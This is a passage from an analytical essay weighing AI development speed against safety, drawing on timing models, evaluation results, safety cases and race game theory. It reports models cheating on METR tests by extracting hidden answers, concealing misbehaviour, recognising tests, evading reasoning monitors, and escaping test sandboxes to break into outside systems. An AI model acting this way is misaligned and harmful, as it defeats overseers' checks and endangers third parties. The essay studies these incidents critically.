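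Minimising existential risk does not always mean waiting, either. Suppose other dangers, such as engineered pandemics, have a 0.1% chance of ending humanity each year, and safe AI would remove them. A two-year delay would then reduce total risk only if it cut the risk from AI by more than 0.2 percentage points, however long the future might be. This threshold is a thousand times the figure in the last row of the table.

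### Counting only people now alive

Bostrom acknowledged in 2003 that someone who cares only about existing people would have to balance speed against safety. His *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) tries to work out that balance for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He compares launching it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease, rather than to Russian roulette, because everyone alive will die without some medical breakthrough.

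He assumes that people have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence would keep their risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, which implies a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the only choice is between launching now and never launching, launching gives people a longer expected life unless the chance that it kills everyone exceeds about 97%. That threshold is high largely because of the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average remaining life, the threshold would be a third.

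With 40 years left on average, about 5% of people die during a two-year delay and miss the long life that a successful launch would have given them. To be worthwhile, the delay must therefore cut the risk by roughly 4 or 5 percentage points, whether success would bring 1,400 years of life or 14,000. This is why the long lifespans Bostrom assumes do not lead to long delays.

His formula recommends launching once the chance of catastrophe falls to (m₀ − m₁) ÷ (m₀ + r). Here m₀ is the present yearly death rate of 1 in 40, m₁ is the later rate of 1 in 1,400, and r is the continuous rate at which safety work reduces the risk. The table shows the resulting waits.

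| Yearly fall in remaining risk | Initial risk 5% | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 19.7 years |
| 20% | Launch now | 3.2 years | 7.3 years | 9.4 years |
| 90% | 0.7 years | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Long waits make sense only when the initial risk is high and safety work progresses fairly slowly. Waits are short when that work is very fast, because researchers soon finish most of it, and usually short when it is very slow, because waiting achieves little.

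Bostrom then finds that discounting future years by 3% a year lengthens most waits, because a very long life counts for less. Waits are shorter if he assumes that life after superintelligence would also be much better. Old, sick and poor people have more to gain from an early launch and less time to wait, so giving extra weight to the worst off favours moving faster.

He also doubts that safety work proceeds at a steady pace. He expects researchers to learn most in the first weeks or months after the system is finished, when they can test it directly and use it to help with the work. He therefore recommends moving fast until the system exists and then pausing, usually for months or a few years, before full deployment, an approach he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The pause could be shorter if the system passes its tests and longer if it fails them.

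The swift part of this advice is riskier than the slow part, because it assumes that developers can safely contain a dangerous system while they study it, and agents have already broken out of their test environments. Bostrom lists many ways a pause could backfire, such as pushing work towards less careful developers or becoming a permanent ban. He also says that his analysis doesn't on its own support any particular policy. When he posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* online, he advised readers not to fixate on the numbers and noted that he had left out the interests of future generations.

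The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström rejects Bostrom's paper as "AI accelerationism" in *full speed ahead*. A footnote suggests one reason for unease. Bostrom notes there that his risk figure could also stand for the expected share of the population that dies. The same calculation would then justify killing 97 of every 100 people so that the other three could live for 1,400 years. Most people would find that monstrous. Raising average life expectancy doesn't justify every means of doing so, and the objection from consent applies fully here.

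### Wealth, long life and risk aversion

Some people expect AI mainly to make them richer, and in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023) the economist Charles Jones asked how much danger that would justify. In his simpler model, AI raises economic growth to 10% a year, and each year of using it carries a 1% chance of human extinction. A year of life in the United States is worth about six times what an average person consumes in a year. As people grow richer, survival becomes more valuable relative to further consumption, so they should stop using the AI when a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption (the 10% growth divided by the 1% risk).

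How soon that happens depends on risk aversion, which in this model measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. At a risk aversion of 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, and people should use AI for 40 years, become 55 times as rich and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. At a risk aversion of 2, they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have run a 4% risk of extinction. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, they should not start at all, even at a risk aversion of 1.

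A second model replaces the yearly danger with a single risk at the start. The table shows the highest risk people should accept, for three levels of risk aversion and three things AI might bring.

| Risk aversion | 10% growth | Unlimited consumption at once | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

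Unlimited wealth adds little in the lower rows because well-being has a ceiling there. At a risk aversion of 2, Jones's figures imply that no amount of money could make a year of life more than a sixth better than it is now. Risking everything for that gain is sensible only if the risk is below one in seven. Ordinary growth would deliver part of the gain anyway, which lowers the limit to about 7%. Longer life is worth much more because people would be risking years of life to gain more of them. In the last column, AI raises life expectancy from 100 years to 200.

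Jones also found that giving more weight to future generations can raise the acceptable risk. If AI halves the death rate and people barely discount the future, the acceptable risk exceeds 90% even at a risk aversion of 3. This need not contradict *Astronomical Waste*, because Jones compares using AI with never using it, while Bostrom compared developing technology sooner with developing it later. Someone who cares about future people might accept a large risk if the alternative were giving up longer lives for every later generation, but still wait a very long time if waiting would reduce the risk.

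Jones says his models leave out the option of delaying AI until it is safer. Tom Houlden (2024) added this option in an extension of *The AI Dilemma*. He corrected an error in his code in 2025, and the new results favoured a pause for some of the values he tried.

### Waiting to learn

Supporters of speed often argue that the more AI promises, the more harm a delay does. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman (2024) found that a new technology's faster growth can instead be a reason to adopt it more slowly. In their model, many sectors of the economy can switch from an old technology to a new one that grows faster. The new one may turn out to have disastrous uses, and if a disaster comes, some sectors that have switched can't switch back.

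As time passes without a disaster, people grow more confident that none will happen. Suppose they start out thinking there is a 20% chance that the technology is disastrous, and that a disaster, if there is one, would take ten years to appear on average. After ten years without a disaster, their estimate should fall to about 8%, and after twenty to about 3%. The best policy is to adopt the technology first in sectors where it can do little damage and spread it slowly, speeding up once people are fairly sure that the technology is safe.

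An invented example shows why fast growth can justify waiting. A sector produces 100 a year with an old technology, and that output grows by 2% a year. A new technology could produce 150 a year. A disaster would do damage worth 180 a year, growing at the same rate as the new technology's output. There is a 1% chance that in the next year a disaster strikes and the sector can't switch back. It would then lose its old output for good and go on suffering damage greater than its new output. If people discount the future by 5% a year and the new output grows by 3% a year, the expected loss is about 48 against an immediate gain of 50, so the sector should switch. If the new output grows by 4%, the expected loss is about 63, and the sector should wait. A short delay also matters less when the benefits will keep growing quickly for a long time.

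Acemoglu and Lensman assume that people are risk-neutral, so the caution in their model comes from irreversible damage and the chance to learn, whereas Jones's results vary widely with risk aversion. They also assume that society learns equally fast however many sectors use the technology. If developers learn mainly from use, as in the driverless-car study, they learn less by waiting. Their analysis is a stronger argument for a gradual rollout than for a complete stop. In the model, companies adopt too fast when other people bear part of the damage, and a government can improve the outcome by barring the technology from the most dangerous sectors until the risk is low enough.

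### What an extra year or two would buy

All these calculations depend on how much safer a delay would make AI, but none of them measures it. In a passage from his September 2026 essay quoted by The Indian Express, Amodei judges that if slowing down gave developers "even an extra year or two" before models become critically capable, and they used that time to improve alignment (getting AI to act as people intend), they could "greatly reduce the risk" of something going seriously wrong.

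That passage gives no figure for "greatly". With an H of 40, a two-year delay passes the break-even rule if it cuts the risk by more than 5 percentage points. If "greatly" means by half, the delay passes whenever the risk starts above 10%. Halving a 6% risk saves only 3 points, so the delay is then worthwhile only to someone who gives some weight to future people or expects AI to improve life only modestly. Amodei said in 2025 that he saw a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". Halving that would save 12.5 points, though he did not mean only extinction.

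His evidence is mostly practical. He calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what goes wrong otherwise. He expects extra time to improve companies' operations, testing and ability to see what happens inside a model. OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face incident supports him to some extent, since the company tightened its isolation and monitoring within weeks. But that is evidence about containing present models. Nobody has observed how two years of alignment research would change the danger from much more capable ones, and Bostrom's burst of early safety progress is an assumption.

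Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with fixed odds. He argues that the size of the risk depends on what developers and governments do. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz agrees in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that developers can make the risk much worse and that safeguards solve most problems with today's systems. But he complains that Amodei asserts, without arguing for it, that the same approach will make later risks very small.

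Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, thinks a slowdown of a year or two is far too short. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), he argues that making the risk very small would take many years, longer than America's lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement.

Amodei's September claim and Lifland's could both be true, because greatly reducing a risk is easier than making it very small. Suppose the risk starts at 25% and halves every two years. It falls to 12.5% after two years but takes ten to drop below 1%. Suppose also that the decision to launch or keep waiting is made every two years. Someone who uses an H of 40 would launch after four years, with the risk at about 6%, because waiting two more years would lower it by only about 3 points. Someone who uses an H of a million would wait 32 years.

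Anthropic's first step is much smaller. For 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it for research on making later models more capable. Häggström, in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), finds the offer so inadequate that he is nearly speechless. With an H of 40, a 14-day delay is justified if it cuts the risk by only about 0.1 points. But six such delays add up to 84 days, less than a quarter of the shorter delay that Amodei said could greatly reduce the risk.

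## Whether the risks can be measured well enough to judge each case

Whether Anthropic's 14-day delay is worthwhile depends on how much it cuts the risk of catastrophe, and nobody can tell that without some way of measuring the risk. Anyone who judges AI projects one at a time has the same problem. Closer decisions require more accurate measurements.

### How accurate an estimate has to be

In the example of the three invented projects, everyone knew the chance of harm. Here the reviewer has only an estimate. A reviewer who goes by expected value should reject a project if its expected loss exceeds its benefit, which means a chance of harm above 1 in 10 for project A and above 1 in 20 for B and C. A reviewer who applies a limit of 1 in 1,000 should reject any project above that figure. The table shows how wrong the estimate would have to be to produce the wrong decision.

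| Project | Estimated chance of harm | Error that misleads a reviewer who uses expected value | Error that misleads a reviewer who applies the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 in 10,000 | Over 1,000 times too low | Over 10 times too low |
| B | 1 in 2,000 | Over 100 times too low | Over 2 times too low |
| C | 1 in 100 | Over 5 times too low | Over 10 times too high |

A reviewer who weighs B's benefit against its risk can underestimate the risk fiftyfold and still be right to approve it, but a threefold error could lead a reviewer who applies the limit to the wrong decision. Poor measurement is therefore not in itself a reason to replace weighing with a numerical limit. Weighing is most vulnerable to poor measurement when the expected loss is a sizeable fraction of the benefit, as with C.

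### One model, three answers

Evaluators usually measure what a model can do rather than estimate the chance of harm directly, since a model that fails at long tasks is unlikely to carry out a long attack without help. METR, a non-profit organisation in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, gives models software tasks that people have also done and rates each task by how long people took. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task that it completes in half of its attempts.

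In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure this for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and detected more cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same set-up. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The result depended on how METR treated such attempts.

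| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

METR considered none of these figures robust. After it discarded the attempts that involved cheating, it had no data for several informative long tasks, so the interval runs from less than two working days to more than five years of full-time work.

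How to judge a model that steals the answer depends on what the reviewer wants to know. An employer should count the attempt as a failure, because the model hasn't shown that it can do the work. Someone worried about break-ins should take the attempt more seriously, because it shows that the model can find and exploit a hidden weakness.

METR still concluded that the model would not make fully automated AI research possible. It based this on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. That was a reasonable judgement, but it relied partly on OpenAI's own figures, and a trend is poor evidence about a model that might depart from it.

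Measurement was already difficult before cheating became a problem. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) reports that METR had put Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at 12 hours, with an interval of 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks, so METR couldn't establish an upper bound. "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it," wrote METR's David Rein.

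### Measurements since June

METR's September evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 was also limited. METR (2026) tested the model's capabilities on five tasks during 10 business days of access and called the evaluation preliminary.

In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published newer METR results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) and warned that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. The new task set includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Faisal reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra, a later OpenAI model, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task the best models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, the best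 models will manage ten-week tasks in a year. METR would then have to pay people to spend ten weeks on a single task, or guess how long it would take them.

Models can't yet take over writing AI evaluations. Newsroom America reports that METR asked them to design new ones and that METR's staff judged none of the results useful.

Some tests become too easy almost as soon as people finish building them. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) spent five months building a simulated company network that it expected to defeat every model released in 2026. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, and its fastest run cost about $50. AISI stressed that the result is only a lower bound on the model's abilities, and a reviewer needs an upper bound to rule out serious harm.

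Measurements from everyday work are less dramatic. By November, OpenAI's agents were completing 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). They succeeded 79% of the time when monitoring training runs but only 25% when writing code for systems that run models. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks and so exaggerate what AI can do in messy real work. Hong (2026) partly supports him in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, which reports that Epoch AI, a research institute, tried six models on tasks from its own work. None met the standard it expects of employees, not even the two that lead its index of benchmark scores.

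OpenAI warns that its staff may have changed which tasks they give to agents as the models improved, so its figures don't measure ability alone. The figures are still better evidence of an agent's benefits than a benchmark is, but they are much less reassuring about its dangers, because an attacker can keep trying. An agent that succeeds in one break-in out of ten is unreliable, but if the attempts are independent, it has about a 90% chance of succeeding at least once in 22 tries. A reviewer who uses one score for both benefit and harm will misjudge at least one of them.

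### Tests that a model can recognise

A model may also behave differently when people are testing it. Bengio and colleagues describe AI behaviour that undermines human control as a major practical challenge to safety testing, and want evaluations that still work when a model can tell it is being tested. OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of this awareness than GPT-6 Astra and, in some tests, was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes both findings in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, expects OpenAI's monitoring of that reasoning to lose its value where it matters most.

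Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a dangerous tendency. A harmless model always passes the reviewer's test, and a dangerous one passes half the time. If the model passes, the reviewer's estimate should fall to about 5%. But if a dangerous model always recognises the test and behaves well in it, a pass is no evidence of safety, and the estimate should stay at 10%.

METR used similar reasoning about GPT-5.6 Sol. The model had cheated and concealed misbehaviour in fairly obvious ways, and OpenAI had caught this and told METR. METR found that reassuring because OpenAI would probably catch worse tendencies too. It could become more concerned if future models showed far fewer faults, because they might have learned to avoid detection. METR thinks that testing before release can't settle whether such a model has fewer faults or is hiding them, and that evaluators would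 need deep access to the developer's internal systems to find out.

### When the tests reached real systems

A few weeks after METR's evaluation, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July 2026. OpenAI says it did not conclude until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. At the end of the month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during misconfigured security tests dating back to April.

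People who put safety first can conclude that evaluation itself failed. Testing is supposed to find dangers before a system can hurt the public, but these tests put outsiders in danger, and one of the victims announced the attack before the developer knew it was responsible. METR's confidence in June that OpenAI would notice serious misbehaviour now looks too generous. In the last two years, leading models have also failed in several new ways that Conitzer isn't sure anyone clearly anticipated, and a reviewer can't weigh a danger that nobody has thought of.

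Supporters of case-by-case judgement can answer that the tests revealed the fault in time. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026), the OpenAI model that reached external systems was unreleased, so OpenAI's pause and tighter containment came before the public could use it. OpenAI then built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond what it is authorised to attack. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time and GPT-6 Astra never did, both without the safeguards that OpenAI adds for public use.

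That is a large improvement, but a score of 0% doesn't mean the risk is zero. If a model makes no unauthorised attacks in 100 runs, its true rate could still be as high as 3%, or 0.3% after 1,000 clean runs. The result also comes from the company that sells the model, and it is weaker evidence if the model can recognise the test.

The two sides are partly talking about different decisions. The tests exposed the fault early enough to affect the decision to release the model, but testing it had already put other organisations at risk. A careful reviewer would therefore judge the test itself as a project that could harm others. Bengio and colleagues wrote that same month that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents. If that is also true of these break-ins, they are better evidence of careless containment than of risks that nobody can measure.

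### What outsiders can check

Even a good measurement is of little use to a reviewer who can't see it. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) collected public information about 30 widely used agents at the end of 2025. Developers disclosed no internal safety test results for 25 of them, and the researchers found no information about third-party testing for 23. Developers had published safety evaluations of the agent itself for only four.

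Missing information doesn't prove that nobody ran the tests. The researchers gave companies four weeks to correct their entries, but only four companies made substantive comments. The researchers also left out evaluations of the underlying models, and nearly all the agents use models from the GPT, Claude or Gemini families, whose developers publish some results. But testing a model in isolation reveals little about what happens once a company connects the model to its email and payments. A customer choosing among these 30 agents at the end of 2025 could seldom have weighed their risks, whatever the developers knew.

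Evaluators with much better access may be unable to publish their most useful evidence. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and concluded in November 2026 that its models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives the uncertainty range as 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful, saying it could help other developers speed up their work. METR acknowledged that the public has to trust its judgement more than it should.

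Companies also decide who gets access. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that METR depends on Anthropic's cooperation, and describes the arrangement as far less independent than bank examination. METR discloses that Anthropic could review and edit its summary of the Opus 5.5 evaluation, and that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusions about GPT-5.6 Sol that relied on confidential information. METR says that OpenAI's review didn't change its conclusions, but it told readers not to treat the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation as formal oversight.

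### Who has to prove what

An inconclusive test stops a project if the developer must show that the system is safe, but not if critics must show that it is dangerous. A time horizon somewhere between 11 and 270 hours wouldn't show that GPT-5.6 Sol is safe or that it is dangerous, so it would block the model's release under the Wingspread statement's burden of proof and allow it under Max More's.

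Who carries the burden of proof also affects how much anyone learns about the risks. If critics carry it, a developer gains by testing and publishing little, and the 25 agents with no disclosed safety results stay on the market by default. Critics can hardly prove that a model is dangerous when its owner holds the evidence. A developer that carries the burden has a reason to test, but also to choose tests that its system will pass.

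A developer can't prove that nothing will ever go wrong, so a rule requiring proof of safety must say how much is enough. In civil cases, a claimant must show that a claim is more likely true than not, while a prosecutor must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. A regulator could accept a month of supervised use as enough evidence that an office agent is safe, and demand much more for an agent that runs its own code on the open internet. Developers should usually carry the burden of proof where harm would be severe or permanent, because they have the data and decide when to proceed. Where harm would be small and repairable, though, the cost of proving safety could keep small firms out of the market.

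### Safety cases

Safety cases are the most developed way for a developer to meet that burden. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) explains that other industries adopted them after accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, when critics argued that fixed design rules didn't make companies examine their systems thoroughly. The developer starts from the assumption that the system is unsafe and has to argue otherwise. A safety case consists mainly of a claim, an argument and evidence, and it states the conditions under which the claim holds.

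Buhl and colleagues sketch what this could look like for a model that anyone with a free account can use:

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | The chance of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people is below 1 in 10 million a year |
| Argument | The model isn't capable enough to cause such harm, even if it tries |
| Evidence | Expert advice on which abilities would be dangerous, tests for those abilities, and reports from outsiders who tried to make the model do harm |
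| Conditions | The developer monitors use, and writes a new case once the model's abilities improve beyond a stated margin |

The weak point is drawing conclusions about safety from test results. Failed tests can support the argument that a model lacks a dangerous ability, provided it was really trying, but tests it passes easily show only that it can do at least that much. Once a model has the dangerous ability, that argument can't be made. By OpenAI's own assessment, GPT-6.2 Astra meets the company's Critical threshold for cybersecurity, so a safety case for it would have to show that its safeguards work or that the model won't misuse its abilities. Buhl and colleagues say that nobody yet knows how to do this reliably for much more dangerous systems. A chance of 1 in 10 million is also far too small to check by counting failures.

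Critics in other industries say that safety cases create false confidence because good ones are hard to write and review. There is little empirical evidence that safety cases prevent accidents, though Buhl and colleagues note that such evidence is hard to produce and that most practitioners consider them effective. In 2026, Feakins and colleagues still described the debate over safety cases for frontier AI as nascent. Even so, a written argument gives an outside reviewer specific assumptions to challenge, which a list of test scores doesn't.

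In September 2026 OpenAI said that safety cases should come before frontier training runs continue. The summer's break-ins support the idea, because the harm occurred before release. But a safety case made before training is finished can't include tests of the finished model, so it has to rely on forecasts and containment. Containment is easier to check, because engineers can find out whether a training environment can reach the internet even if they don't know what the model would do there.

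### When measurement is good enough

Judging each case separately is defensible when the likely error in the risk estimate is too small to change the decision. Reviewers also need tests hard enough to show a model's limits, and evidence open to independent examination. An agent that reorders printer paper easily meets these conditions, since its owner can count its mistakes and reverse them. An agent that writes and runs its own code may meet them inside a sealed environment. The most capable models of 2026 don't, at least for severe harm, because evaluators can't yet say how capable they are.

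For those models, someone who favors weighing safety against speed has to proceed in small steps that produce evidence, or accept only projects whose benefits greatly exceed even pessimistic estimates of harm. Someone who puts safety first has a stronger case for caution, including the argument for choosing by the worst case. But they also need measurements to decide which projects could be catastrophic, and to compare the risks of building a system with the risks of not building it. Rules about containment avoid much of this difficulty because they apply before anyone estimates the danger.

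Poor measurement doesn't help the case for speed much either. An unmeasured risk may still be large, and testing can be worth a delay even if it makes the system no safer. Suppose project C has either a 1 in 1,000 or a 1 in 10 chance of causing a loss of 100,000, and the two are equally likely. The expected loss is 5,050 against a benefit of 5,000, so a reviewer who goes by expected value would narrowly reject it. If six months of testing would reveal the true risk but reduce the benefit to 4,500, the developer would build C only if the risk was low, for a net value of 4,400. There is a half chance of that, so the option to test first is worth 2,200. Someone who wants C built soon therefore has a good reason to support testing first, as long as the tests can distinguish the two risks.

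## Whether commitments hold under competition

A developer that tests a system and finds a high risk still has to give up the launch. By then it may have spent a lot of money, and a rival may be about to release something similar. Many people who want a fixed safety priority expect developers to judge badly then, so they want companies to commit themselves beforehand. Their argument holds only if companies keep those commitments once they have a reason to break them.

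### Promises that are hard to keep

In 1977 the economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott showed that the best policy to announce may not be the best one to carry out later, a problem known as time inconsistency. In one of their examples, a government doesn't want people to live on a flood plain, so it announces that it won't build dams there. But once families have moved in, protecting them is better than leaving them to the floods, so a sensible government builds the dams. People foresee this and build their houses despite the announcement.

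Suppose an AI company promises to hold back a new agent until its safeguards are ready. If its teams finish the safeguards on time, the agent is worth 90 to the company. If the safeguards are late, releasing the agent without them is worth 70, after allowing for the likely harm, and waiting is worth 50. A manager deciding at that point will release it. The teams expect this and neglect the safeguards, so the company ends up with 70. If the staff know that the company really would wait, they finish on time, and the company gets 90 without ever having to wait. A binding rule can therefore be worth having even though following it would look like a mistake once the safeguards were late.

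The other reason for a developer to bind itself is that, under pressure, it will tend to find its own risks acceptable, even if nobody lies. Suppose each review independently has a 20% chance of wrongly clearing an unsafe agent. If managers can order up to two more reviews after a refusal and stop at the first approval, the agent's chance of getting through rises from 20% to 49%.

Kydland and Prescott wanted the rules for economic policy to be slow and difficult to change, and suggested that new rules take effect only after two years. An AI company could similarly promise a year's notice before weakening its safety policy. It would then have to follow a bad rule for a year after discovering that it was bad. But without some such obstacle, the people who can rewrite the policy could abandon it as soon as they no longer wanted to keep it.

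### Two companies that can't be sure of each other

Competition can lead two sides to break a promise they would both like to keep. Suppose two companies each choose between developing a powerful system carefully and racing. The table shows what one company gets, and the same numbers apply to the other.

| | The other is careful | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| **This company is careful** | 10 | 0 |
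| **This company races** | 7 | 4 |

In a model of two competing companies, both do best when both are careful. If only one races, it wins the market with a riskier product and the careful one gets nothing. If each trusts the other to be careful, neither wants to race. But a company that thinks its rival has a 50% chance of racing expects a payoff of 5 from being careful and 5.5 from racing, so it races, and a rival with the same doubt does too. Being careful is the better choice only if the chance that the rival is careful exceeds 57%.

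Reassurance is enough in this situation, but not if racing past a careful rival is worth 12. Each company then gains by racing whatever the other does, and both end up with 4 when they could have had 10. A penalty of 3 for racing helps in both cases. In the first, it lowers the confidence each company needs in the other's caution from 57% to 14%. In the second, it cuts the payoff from racing past a careful rival from 12 to 9, which is less than the 10 from joint caution, so joint caution becomes worth keeping.

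The rewards for racing are large. Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that companies will spend more than $7 trillion on scaling AI over five years, which developers will have to earn back. She adds that OpenAI and Anthropic are preparing to sell shares to the public and need steadily better models to justify their valuations.

### When a state would choose to pause

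Countries face a similar choice. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* that a moratorium on superintelligence can serve a state's own interest, though many people assume that each state would gain by racing. In their model, two states each choose to race or to pause for safety. If a state that raced wins, there is a 15% chance of catastrophe, while a state that paused and still wins does so safely. A safe win is worth 1. A safe defeat is worth less, and 0 if the winner takes all. A catastrophe is worth −C to each state, so if C is 5, it is five times as bad as a safe win is good.

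The table applies their formulas to a winner-takes-all contest between two equally strong states, where there is little uncertainty about how much capability it takes to build superintelligence.

| Cost of catastrophe (C) | What each state does |
|---|---|
| Below about 1.6 | Races, even if the other pauses |
| About 1.6 to 8.9 | Pauses if it expects the other to pause, and races if it expects a race |
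| Above about 8.9 | Pauses, even if the other races |

The middle row describes the situation of the two companies that need reassurance. Anyone who thinks superintelligence could kill everybody will probably put C well above 8.9, and the lower rows show why such a person sees no sense in racing.

An unequal contest is less stable. Suppose one state has an 88% chance of winning if both behave alike. Once C passes about 1.4, this leader does better to pause even if its rival races, although pausing lowers its chance of winning to 62%. The state behind keeps racing until C reaches about 3.6. Between those values, the leader pauses while its rival races, which gives the less careful state a better chance of winning.

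The pause in this model is milder than the word "moratorium" suggests, because it removes all risk of catastrophe and one of the two states still builds superintelligence safely. If a joint pause meant that nobody ever built it and both sides got nothing, C would have to exceed about 5.7, instead of 1.6, before a state would keep to the pause alongside its rival. The model has only two players, who each choose once. Roussel and colleagues expect that more players would make a pause harder to sustain.

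In practice, whether commitments hold depends on how severe leaders believe a catastrophe would be. Roussel and colleagues argue that this belief is growing stronger, citing opinion polls, the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park and the government safety institutes that followed. Their paper has not been peer reviewed, and two of the seven researchers are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence.

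For lesser disasters, a company's C is smaller than a state's, because the public bears much of the damage. Companies are therefore more likely than governments to be in the top row.

### The promise Anthropic withdrew

Anthropic made the best-known attempt by an AI company to bind itself. Its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 required the company to have stricter safeguards in place if a model passed a certain level of capability. It also committed Anthropic to keeping the risk from its own models acceptable whatever other developers did.

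Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) ended that commitment, including the pledge to pause if safeguards were inadequate. The company now separates the measures it will take regardless of competitors from a stricter set that it recommends to the whole industry but "cannot commit to following" alone. Its main reason, as in the payoff table, is that if a careful developer stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research.

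Anthropic's announcement gave further reasons. The thresholds had proved much vaguer than the company expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that the risk was high either. A longer laboratory trial was also ambiguous, and such trials take so long that stronger models are available before they finish. Governments had moved slowly. No single company could provide some of the security that more capable models needed, and Anthropic cited a RAND report that called the highest level of security "currently not possible".

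Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, concluded that from then on there were "no commitments, only statements of intent". He accepts that Anthropic had reserved the right to change the policy, but thinks the old promises, and Anthropic's habit of treating any breach as serious, had been very good for safety.

Whether this was time inconsistency depends on what Anthropic had learned. It is sensible to drop a rule after discovering a flaw in it, and the vague thresholds were such a flaw. But Anthropic already knew that acting alone would be difficult. By its own account, it had recognised in 2023 that it would probably be unable to provide some later safeguards by itself, and had hoped that governments would be coordinating by then. When they weren't, it gave up the promise before it required a costly pause, and wrote that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen".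 Kydland and Prescott's argument suggests that people would expect such a promise to fail, and Anthropic itself had thought it probably couldn't keep this one alone.

Anthropic announced Version 3.0 of the policy and put it into effect on the same day. A delay between the two would have made the old rule hard to escape. The policy had reached Version 3.4 by 8 July.

The old rule had effects while it lasted. When Anthropic couldn't tell in May 2025 whether its models had passed the threshold for biological and chemical weapons, it applied the stricter safeguards. It credits the policy with pushing it to build better filters against dangerous requests, and notes that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months of the first version. These are the company's own judgements, but the safeguards exist. Anthropic says they came at "reasonable costs" to its operations. It withdrew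 the rule when it expected compliance to become much more burdensome.

Anthropic retained some promises that apply only when it can be confident that other developers are doing the same. Such promises suit two companies that would both prefer to be careful, but they achieve nothing if each waits for the other to go first or neither can see what the other is doing.

### Pauses without a promise

Within months of dropping its pledge, Anthropic paused some of its work anyway. After its models broke into outside systems, Axios reported, it stopped outside security tests of unreleased models and briefly stopped its own tests. It also halted the riskier kinds of reinforcement learning (training by reward) for several weeks. Most of that training had resumed by the start of September.

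OpenAI took several such steps, and one came close to following a rule. Its Preparedness Framework calls for safeguards during development, as well as at release, once a model reaches the Critical level. In August, OpenAI said it couldn't rule out this level for GPT-6 Astra's cybersecurity skills and paused internal work that didn't meet stronger controls, according to Reuters (August 2026) in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*. Even under the framework, someone still had to decide which controls were strong enough.

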